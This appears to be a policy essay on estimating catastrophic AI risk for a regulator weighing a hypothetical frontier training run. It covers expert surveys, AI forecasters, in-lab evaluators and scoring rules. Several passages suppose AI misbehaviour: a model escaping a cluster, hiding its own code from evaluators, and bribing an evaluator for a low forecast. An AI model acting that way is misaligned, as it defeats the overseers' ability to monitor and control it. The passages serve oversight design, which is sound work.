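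| Delphi study, 2025 | Experts, mean | Dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion of losses or comparable intangible harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% |

The experts' figures for 2030 range from 0.08% to 21.5%, a factor of more than 250. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions of catastrophe. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. A Delphi catastrophe also need not kill anybody if it costs enough money or destroys enough of a society's institutions. LEAP gives an idea of how much the threshold alone can matter, because the same panel assessed both a small and a large disaster. For 2050, the experts put the probability of the small one at 62% and the large one at between 1% and 5%, making the small one 12 to 62 times as likely.

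The results are much closer when the definition stays the same. The tournament's 0.35% lies between LEAP's figures for slow and rapid progress, even though FRI surveyed the two groups almost four years apart.

The threshold doesn't explain the whole difference, though. LEAP's experts thought that if the smaller event happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance that it would have happened by 2031. This implies a probability of about 15% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), which is lower than the Delphi study's 21.5%, even though an event that kills 50 people is far more likely than one that kills a million. Some of the remaining difference may come from intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy, and some from the use of a mean instead of a median.

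People may also have added up losses differently. The FBI recorded almost $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, not all of it involving AI. Five years of losses at that rate would total more than $100 billion without any single disaster. A Delphi expert might have counted that total, but LEAP's question was about one event.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their 24 figures. The risks overlap and probably have common causes, and the experts never estimated the total. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

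Experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question, so definitions can't explain the gap between them. Superforecasters also aren't optimistic about every kind of AI harm. In LEAP they gave the smaller event a 70% chance by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%, and in FRI's biorisk survey their answers were similar to the experts'. They seem to expect AI to do serious damage, but to doubt that the damage will escalate to hundreds of millions of deaths.

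None of these studies gives the regulator a ready-made number for Run A. They cover all AI systems over the whole period, and none uses a threshold of 10,000 deaths.

### What a record on ordinary questions can show

A good record on short-term questions shows that a forecaster can find relevant evidence, avoid overconfidence and change their mind at about the right speed. But it is only weak evidence that they can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, because people get almost no feedback on risks that small.

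Counting past cases doesn't help much either when there are few of them. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability p in each of n comparable, independent cases. The chance that none of them ends in catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For example, the 60 failed attacks on the cluster put the upper bound on an attacker's chance of success at about 5%. Supporting a claim that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a catastrophe, and supporting the regulator's limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000.

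Three hundred safe runs give only an upper bound on the risk, because they are consistent with a 1% risk but also with one in a billion. The bigger problem is that the bound holds only if the runs are comparable. If Run A's model has abilities that no earlier model had, 300 safe runs of weaker models may be almost irrelevant. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would describe current technology, while people are worried about future systems.

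Larger samples are available for individual steps in a risk model. A developer could run 3,000 simulated escape attempts against a monitoring program. If the program caught all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for attempts of that kind would be 0.1%.

### The argument that these numbers are unfit for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a particular number is right. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reissued the essay in 2026 with a new introduction, which says that the latest estimates are no more rigorous.

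One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses. Human extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class, or set of similar past cases. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

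A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, know how their frequency falls as size increases, and can work out how large an impact it would take to ruin agriculture worldwide. They can therefore estimate the chance of a catastrophe nobody has seen. Forecasters have no equivalent model of AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave.

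Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only a personal judgement, and people's judgements vary widely. In the tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in. Averaging the answers doesn't solve the problem if most forecasters share the same biases.

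The essay argues that a good track record is not enough reason to trust a judgement about very small risks that a forecaster can't fully explain, because no practical record would reveal whether the forecaster exaggerates such risks. Its example has two forecasters, F and G, who answer different questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, but answers 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so greatly exaggerates the smallest risks. Each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

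Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters' errors on AI mostly overstate the risk. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to someone who forecasts 0% for an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

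Finally, a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify the restriction to them. The essay argues that in a liberal democracy, this justification should not rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, companies and researchers who would lose from a ban on releasing model weights are entitled to a better reason than a forecaster's hunch.

The two researchers do accept forecasts of AI's test results and economic effects, and Narayanan advises LEAP. They think governments should choose policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development.

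### Replies to the argument

Molly Hickman, who helped run the tournament and later worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. Probabilities can also be used alongside scenarios and verbal predictions.

The regulator also can't avoid relying on a probability by refusing to write one down. Suppose Run A would bring benefits worth $5 billion, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. A regulator who weighs the two and approves the run is acting as though the added risk is below 0.5%, and one who refuses is acting as though it is above. Leaving out the number makes this judgement harder to challenge. But even though every decision implies some probability, a forecaster's estimate may still be inaccurate.

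Numbers also reveal disagreements that words would hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They use the story to show how differently people interpret the same number. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how much her view differed from theirs.

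Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay when the newsletter was called AI Snake Oil, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They write that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That rule is reasonable for a new law that affects everybody, but less convincing for Run A, where the developer is asking permission to expose other people to a danger they haven't agreed to.

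### Which objections survive

The strongest objection is that nobody has a validated method for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, and forecasting researchers largely agree. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can achieve with rare or unprecedented events. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a final estimate of 0.09% as different from one of 0.12%.

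The lack of a reference class matters less for Run A than for human extinction. Epidemics, industrial accidents and cyberattacks are imperfect guides to an event that kills 10,000 people, but they show something about how such events spread and how quickly people respond. Forecasters still have almost no evidence about how likely a more capable model is to escape and keep evading its developers.

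Narayanan and Kapoor overstate how hard it is to detect poor calibration. Their estimates of the number of questions needed are very large because their two forecasters, F and G, answer different questions, and only about one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough. About 10,000 would be enough to expose a forecaster who never gives a probability below 0.1%. Researchers could draw such questions from fields with many rare events to forecast, such as bank failures or dam collapses. But a forecaster who predicted dam collapses well might still be wrong about AI.

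The claim that errors mostly exaggerate the risk is also doubtful. Both groups underestimated progress on the four AI questions scored so far in the tournament, which would tend to make their risk estimates too low. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons for underestimation because they are answering people who want restrictions, but a regulator ruling on an application has to consider reasons for error in both directions.

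Their demand for public justification still holds, but as a rule about how to use the estimate. The regulator should publish the reasons behind the forecasts and let outsiders challenge them. It can't refuse to act on any belief that reasonable people reject, because the developer's belief that Run A is safe is controversial too.

Forecasters' unreliability matters more when their forecasts are close to the limit. Four of the five forecasts for Run A are above the 0.1% limit, and so is the result of every pooling rule the regulator compared. If the panel's median of 1% is the best guide, the true risk is below the limit only if the panel has overestimated it more than tenfold. If the forecasts had ranged from 0.01% to 1%, the decision would have depended on which forecasters the regulator believed.

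### Whether experts or superforecasters deserve more weight

The evidence so far doesn't justify a strong preference for either superforecasters or experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI benchmarks. Tournament participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, and superforecasters were better than experts at predicting those forecasts. However, Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

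More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91), which is almost no evidence. Researchers need questions on which the groups give very different answers and neither answer is close to zero.

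The questions should also concern the later steps in Carlsmith's argument. Researchers could ask both groups how many AI agents will escape controlled environments in the next two years, how long developers will take to notice, how much damage the worst incident will do, and whether governments will then tighten the rules. If the superforecasters are right about the world's ability to contain damage, incidents should become more frequent without becoming much more severe, and warnings should lead to precautions. The experts' view would gain support if capable systems repeatedly got past defences the superforecasters had expected to hold. LEAP's question about an event that kills 50 people won't show which group is right, because their answers were so similar.

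A randomised experiment could test a different explanation, that superforecasters give low estimates because they lack technical knowledge. Researchers would give half of them several weeks of technical training and access to independent AI specialists, then score both groups on new questions about AI incidents. If the trained group became more accurate and also raised its estimates of catastrophe, that would be evidence for the experts' higher figures. Researchers should also recruit AI experts at random from the field and train half of them in forecasting. If the trained experts became more accurate and lowered their risk estimates, the superforecasters' figures would look more credible.

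Until such results exist, the regulator should give the two groups equal weight and publish their estimates separately. With 30 experts and 88 superforecasters in one pool, as in the tournament, the median would mostly reflect the superforecasters' view just because there were more of them.

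## Using AI models as forecasters

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An AI model can answer the same question every week, along with hundreds of related ones. The regulator in the Run A example could add AI models to its panel, use them to track the risk after the panel reports, or replace the panel with them.

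### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model can give a probability for almost any event, but its training data end months before the question is asked. Forecasting systems therefore include software that lets the model search for news, read the results and search again before it answers.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model research the question separately, and each gives a probability with its reasons. A single run is unreliable because it may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate, and averaging the runs helps a lot. When the researchers had another model read all the forecasts and choose a final answer, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. They got better results from a supervisor model that looks for disagreements and runs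 extra searches to settle them.

The last step is a statistical correction, a form of extremising. Language models tend to answer too close to 50%, for example 60% when 85% would be right, so the system moves its answer towards 0% or 100%. This could badly distort the estimate for Run A. A correction strong enough to turn 60% into 85% multiplies the log odds by about 4.3, which would turn a 1% risk into about 3 in a billion.

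Other systems have the opposite problem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) limits every pooled forecast to between 5% and 95%, to avoid huge penalties for confident mistakes. The lowest possible forecast is therefore 50 times the regulator's limit of 0.1%. Both adjustments make sense for ordinary questions, but the regulator would have to remove them and would then know less about the system's accuracy.

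### ForecastBench and the parity claim

When researchers test a forecasting system on past events, they can't easily tell whether it predicted the answer or learned it from its training data. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test, run by FRI, that avoids this problem by using only questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Software generates half of each round's 500 questions from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

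*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters still modestly outperformed GPT-4.5, the best model tested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

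Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions in later rounds. To compare them, FRI adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's, as *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains. If the market price is 20%, a forecaster gives 10%, and the event doesn't happen, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters averaged −0.0173 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, and Cassi's system averaged −0.0220 on its own questions.

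FRI's statistical test comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. FRI therefore says its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead. It also warns that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, and has announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

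Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the humans in the test worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising their forecasts, so the test may understate what they can do. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but its description of the test is consistent with FRI's own caveats.

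The market prices are a bigger problem for Run A, which has no reliable market price to start from, so part of the accuracy in these tests may not carry over. Human and AI participants in the main competition could see a recent price for each market question. Dominus, a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of entries tested. FRI's basic models, which lack the search tools of the leading systems, scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and copying the price would have scored about 71.

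### Questions that are harder than the tests

The regulator's question about Run A is conditional on the run going ahead. FRI staff told Astral Codex Ten that about a year earlier they had tested AI models on conditional questions, and the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood the concept. The staff expected models to improve gradually but thought they were still behind top superforecasters.

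Forecasts of what a decision would cause are harder to test, because researchers never see what would have happened otherwise. FRI is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to get round this. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, replay it many times and compare the measured effect with the forecasts. The results won't show how well models forecast real events, but they could show whether models confuse causes with correlations.

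Like people, AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, within the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among their failures. FRI staff say that telling a model to assume faster progress doesn't fix the problem, because the model raises its answers to all AI questions without working out the implications.

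### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute now uses AI models to forecast catastrophes directly. It launched a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), on September 11, 2026. According to the launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on a general index of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, the four models came from only two companies, OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5).

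Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes. The published forecast is the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two. The first forecasts for an event that kills at least 10% of humanity were:

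| Period | Caused by AI | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The 6% for 2050 is three times the median from FRI's panel of human experts. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two must both have been at least 4.5% to average 6%, so Opus 5's forecast was far below the other three. If one of those three had also been 1.5%, the median would have been between 3% and 4.5%. The published figure can therefore change substantially when a new model enters the top four.

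AIRO's forecast can also change quickly. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a newspaper column from September 23, gave its figure for 2050 as less than 5%. Less than two weeks earlier, the forecast had been 6%. The fall could reflect news or random variation between runs.

The figures in the table pass two simple consistency checks, since the risk from AI never exceeds the risk from all causes and longer periods never have lower risks. Another check is to repeat a question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models about the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, five times at each setting. Lasting differences between models and settings accounted for 54% of the variation in single answers, and the rest was random. With averages of five answers, the share rose to 85%. The regulator should therefore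 run each model several times. It should also vary the wording, which Kauk did not do, and ask for both odds and percentages, as with the human panel.

AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest score on the ability index six months ahead, then estimates the risk again assuming faster progress, with the score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would turn 0.47% into about 0.67%. This factor deserves less trust than the main figures because it comes from a conditional forecast.

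The regulator couldn't take its answer for Run A from the dashboard. AIRO covers all AI systems, and its questions about smaller disasters count economic damage as well as deaths, treating $220 billion as equal to 100,000 deaths. At that rate, a cyberattack that cost $22 billion and killed nobody would count as 10,000 deaths. The models also have no access to the developer's private records.

### Abaluck's proposal for evaluators inside the companies

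Abaluck would give AI forecasters those records. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems on top of frontier models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes.

Each evaluator would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer continued as planned. The regulator would see the results on a dashboard. Developers above a certain size or capability would need permission for any training run or release with a forecast risk above a set limit. If the forecast risk later rose above the limit, the most natural response would be to pause further frontier development while human auditors investigated. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

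Suppose that in week six of Run A, the evaluators learn from logs that the model has found an unexpected connection between two parts of the cluster. Their forecast rises from 0.08% to 0.4%, and the regulator pauses the run. The developer removes the connection and auditors check the work. The forecast risk of resuming falls to 0.07% and stays there for a month, so the run resumes. With a capability threshold, the regulator might have done nothing, because the model had not failed a test. Abaluck's main argument is that a forecast can give earlier warning than tests, which may reveal a dangerous ability only after it has appeared.

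The evaluators would have to pass three tests before the regulator relied on them. First, they would have to use inside information to beat public forecasts of events such as release dates and the test scores of unreleased models. Second, they would have to predict possible precursors of catastrophe. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human, and evaluators could predict the speed-up that later models would achieve on harder programs. Third, they would have to outperform superforecasters or prediction markets on the same questions. Until they did, superforecasters would also make forecasts, but less often than the evaluators.

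When Abaluck wrote in June, the best models seemed roughly as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. A month later, FRI announced that models had matched superforecasters. That result doesn't fully validate using models to estimate the risk of a training run, because the ForecastBench entrants had no inside information and the questions weren't about precursors of catastrophe.

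### Shared mistakes

Several AI forecasters may be little better than one if they make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

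n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, four models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth only 1.3. Four people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.5.

Spiro's figure probably overstates the problem. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no false beliefs, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. The models were also old and could not search the web. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods explain the correlation, but did not test them separately.

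Newer models seem to have a similar weakness. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best team included four of the models. Removing Grok 4 from it lowered accuracy the most, even though Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, because its answers were less like the others'. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro had little effect. The exact differences are uncertain with so few questions, but the result is a reason to choose evaluators partly for how their answers differ, whereas AIRO chooses them by general ability.

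### Borrowed estimates

The models in Kauk's survey came from 33 developers, yet the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The middle 90% of AI researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written, including published surveys, as modified by later training. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts. The question had no deadline, so the 10% can't be compared directly with AIRO's figures.

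Kauk's models had no web access, but AIRO's can search for published estimates. Using those estimates is reasonable, since a human forecaster would do the same. But if the models only repeat the human panel's conclusion, the regulator might mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

The regulator could measure this effect by running the models on the Run A file with and without other people's probabilities. FRI already does something similar with market prices on ForecastBench. If removing the published estimates changed a model's answer from 1% to 0.05%, the 1% would have come mostly from those estimates. If the answer hardly changed, the model might still have learned the estimates during training, so this test can't rule out that it relied on them.

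### Conflicts of interest

A developer might also have trained some of the models that evaluate its run. Suppose Run A's developer made two of the four evaluators, and each of those estimates the risk at 0.01%, while the other two estimate 0.2% and 1%. The median is 0.105%, almost exactly at the regulator's limit. Without the developer's own models, it would be 0.6%. This could happen without deliberate rigging, because ordinary training might leave a model too confident in its developer's methods.

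Abaluck proposes using evaluators from different sources and not telling the developers which ones. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to rewrite its safety documents until a particular model gives a low forecast. But only a few competing companies make the strongest models. Excluding the developer's models from the Run A assessment would leave those of its rivals, who might benefit if the run were refused. The regulator should exclude the developer's models from the official forecast, publish their answers separately, and try to include at least one model from outside the leading companies, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

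The model in training might also try to influence an evaluator, for instance by offering it something in return for a low forecast. Abaluck proposes that any detected communication between the two trigger an alert and a severe regulatory response.

### Hidden records and leaked secrets

An evaluator can underestimate the risk if the records it reads are incomplete. For example, a developer that expects a pause might keep its most worrying results in private messages. Abaluck recommends regular audits to check that the records are complete, and fines, loss of permission to train, or criminal charges for deliberate concealment. These penalties don't work on a model that hides its own code from the evaluators. Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent this, so evaluators would have to allow for it in their forecasts.

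Giving AI evaluators access to a lab's code also risks leaking its secrets. If an Anthropic model inspected OpenAI's code through Anthropic's ordinary commercial service, Anthropic might be able to copy the code. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators in a secure facility with no outgoing network connection. Only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator would leave the facility.

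One drawback of that arrangement is that evaluators couldn't send search requests to the internet, and Alur and colleagues found search to be critical to accuracy. The facility could instead receive a fresh copy of a news archive every day, which evaluators could search without sending anything out. Sealed explanations are a harder problem, because the regulator needs to justify a refusal in public. It could publish a summary with the technical secrets removed and let independent reviewers read the full version.

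### What AI forecasters could do for Run A

The strongest case at present is for using AI models to monitor the risk between human panels. After a panel reported, the models could reread the logs and the news every week and alert the regulator if their forecast rose. Even a biased model could be useful, provided its bias stayed roughly constant, because the regulator would be watching for changes in the forecast.

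An alert should lead to a human review instead of an automatic pause. Suppose random variation pushes the weekly forecast over the limit one week in twenty. The chance of at least one false alarm over the 17 weeks of Run A would be about 58%. Requiring two high readings in a row would reduce that chance to about 4%, but would delay a genuine warning by a week. The regulator could make an exception for direct evidence of an escape, which would justify stopping the run at once.

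AI models could also contribute to the panel, but their answers should count as one forecast. The five human forecasts for Run A combine to 1.4% using the geometric mean of odds. If four similar models all estimate 0.3%, counting them as one forecast lowers the result to 1.1%, while counting them as four lowers it to 0.7%. The human members should give their first estimates before they see the models' forecast. The panel should then publish its result with and without the models.

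The evidence doesn't yet support replacing the human panel with AI models. The parity result covers only short-term questions, half of which had a market price, and models have done worse on conditional questions like the one about Run A. If AI evaluators passed Abaluck's three tests and a new comparison with superforecasters working in teams, the regulator could reasonably use them alone for routine runs and have a human panel check a random sample.

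## Keeping forecasters honest when the catastrophe cannot be scored

Organisations often pay forecasters for accuracy to reward honesty and effort. The regulator in the Run A example can't rely on this. A catastrophe is so unlikely that slightly distorting a forecast would hardly change anyone's expected pay. And if a high estimate leads the regulator to refuse the run, nobody will find out what it would have done.

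### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score for one forecast is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, which *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) lists among the more popular proper rules, depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. With natural logarithms, the penalty is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

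If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes the risk of Run A is 1% but reports 0.1% adds 0.009², or about 0.00008, to their expected penalty. If the regulator deducted £10,000 times the Brier score from a bonus, this misreport would cost the forecaster 81p on average, whereas reporting 30% when they believed 40% would cost £100. To make the first misreport cost £1,000, the regulator would have to multiply the score by about £12 million. An honest forecaster would then owe about £12 million if the catastrophe happened.

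The logarithmic score is harsher, and the same misreport raises the expected penalty by about 0.014. But that increase comes almost entirely from the rare runs that end in catastrophe. After a run without one, the penalty is 0.010 for a forecaster who said 1% and 0.001 for one who said 0.1%, so the less accurate forecaster scores better. After a catastrophe, the penalties are 4.6 and 6.9.

Suppose a panel answers five independent questions a year, each with a true risk of 1%. After one year, a forecaster who always says 0.1% has a 95% chance of having a better logarithmic score than one who always says 1%. The accurate forecaster would need about 500 questions, or a century, to have a 96% chance of being ahead.

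Payment fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to collect on a bet. Two people can partly get round this by having the sceptic pay £100 today and the worried person repay a larger sum later if humanity survives. But for a 1% risk the fair repayment is only £101 plus interest, so a small disagreement about interest rates would matter more than the risk. Run A's threshold of 10,000 deaths avoids the problem of collecting, but such events are still rare.

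### When the forecast stops the run

If the regulator refuses Run A, only the forecast for a world without the run can be checked, because no one will learn what would have happened had it gone ahead.

A forecaster can exploit the lack of a score. Suppose the panel's honest estimates combine to 0.08%, just under the regulator's limit of 0.1%. One of the five members worries about being remembered as the person who called a catastrophe unlikely, and multiplies their odds by ten. Under the geometric mean of odds, the final estimate rises to about 0.13%, the regulator refuses the run, and nobody can show that the member was wrong. Another member might report a lower probability than they believe, because an approved run will almost certainly end without a catastrophe and improve their record.

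Economists have studied this problem in decision markets, where people bet on the outcome of each option, as they would in Hanson's futarchy. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two programmers. The market gives programmer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and programmer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with B's figure but believes A's should be 70%. Correcting A's figure earns a reward only if the manager hires A, and an honest report would leave B ahead. So the expert pushes B's figure below 70% and profits when the manager hires A.

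The lie about B costs nothing, because the market cancels all bets on the programmer the manager didn't hire. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* makes the same point about any option that the decision-maker rejects. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that asking for a separate forecast for each option stops the decision from distorting each forecast's meaning, but gives the forecaster a new way to influence which option is chosen.

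### Honesty by lottery

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honest reporting the best strategy for every expert in a decision market if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. With only one expert, a rule can at least get that person to reveal the best option. Chen and co-authors extended the result, showing that strict honesty, where a truthful report earns more than any other, is possible only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen.

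Suppose two forecasters disagree only about what would happen under an option that the decision-maker is certain to reject. No outcome will show which of them is right, so no payment can give both of them a reason to report their beliefs truthfully.

Chen and colleagues also show how a lottery can keep forecasters honest. The decision-maker gives every option a nonzero chance of being chosen, then divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the option selected. For Run A, the regulator might let one in every 100 high-risk runs go ahead at random and multiply the forecaster's score by 100 when it does. The forecaster's expected score is then the same as if every run went ahead (0.01 × 100 = 1), so forecasters gain nothing by trying to influence the decision.

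The lottery would give forecasters no reason to be honest, because they would expect the regulator to break its promise to follow the result. If the panel puts a run's risk at 5%, a 1 in 100 lottery exposes the public to a risk of 0.05% before the draw, which is below the regulator's limit. But if the draw picked the run, the regulator would have to allow something it believed had a 1 in 20 chance of killing at least 10,000 people, while it still had the power to refuse. It could not justify that to the public as a way of keeping forecasters honest. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to follow the lottery isn't credible even from a manager who risks only hiring the slower programmer.

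A smaller chance, such as one in a million, would add almost no danger, but the regulator would have to multiply scores by a million. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small chances make rewards highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large worst-case losses.

Refusing some safe-looking runs at random wouldn't meet the condition either, because the dangerous runs would still have no chance of approval. Asking forecasters to imagine that the regulator decides at random makes the question clearer, but the question still won't resolve if the regulator refuses the run.

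### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

The lottery result also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. Someone who owns shares in the developer, or who has campaigned against frontier training, also cares about the decision. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) prove in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that no payment scheme with a limited budget can guarantee that such people won't distort the decision, unless the decision ignores their forecasts.

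In their main example, a city asks experts about the chance of extreme weather and spends more on flood barriers if the average answer is higher. The distortion that even the best payment scheme can't rule out is roughly

(experts' total stake ÷ payment budget) × ℓ² ÷ n

where ℓ is how steeply spending rises with the forecast and n is the number of experts. Doubling the number of experts halves the distortion, while doubling the steepness quadruples it. A rule that allows a run at 0.09% and bans it at 0.11% is about as steep as a rule can be, so forecasts near the limit are the ones to check most carefully. Conditions that tighten gradually as the estimate rises would give a dishonest forecaster less to gain.

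Wüthrich and colleagues also consider bribery. A large enough payment budget can make bribes unprofitable, but the size needed depends on what the briber stands to gain. If approval of Run A were worth $5 billion to the developer and the panel's accuracy bonuses came to $5 million, the developer's gain would be a thousand times the budget. The theory also covers an easier case than the regulator's, because the city will learn whether the storm came even if it builds no barriers, while the regulator won't learn what a refused run would have done.

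### Scoring nearer events

The regulator can score the panel on related events that happen sooner and more often. *Proxy Forecasting* suggests using such substitutes to avoid the lottery. For Run A, members might forecast whether a hired team will break out of the cluster before the decision, how well a rival's next model will do on hacking tests, or how many AI agents will escape controlled environments in the coming year. All of these questions resolve even if the regulator refuses the run, whereas a forecast of the first checkpoint's test results resolves only if the run goes ahead.

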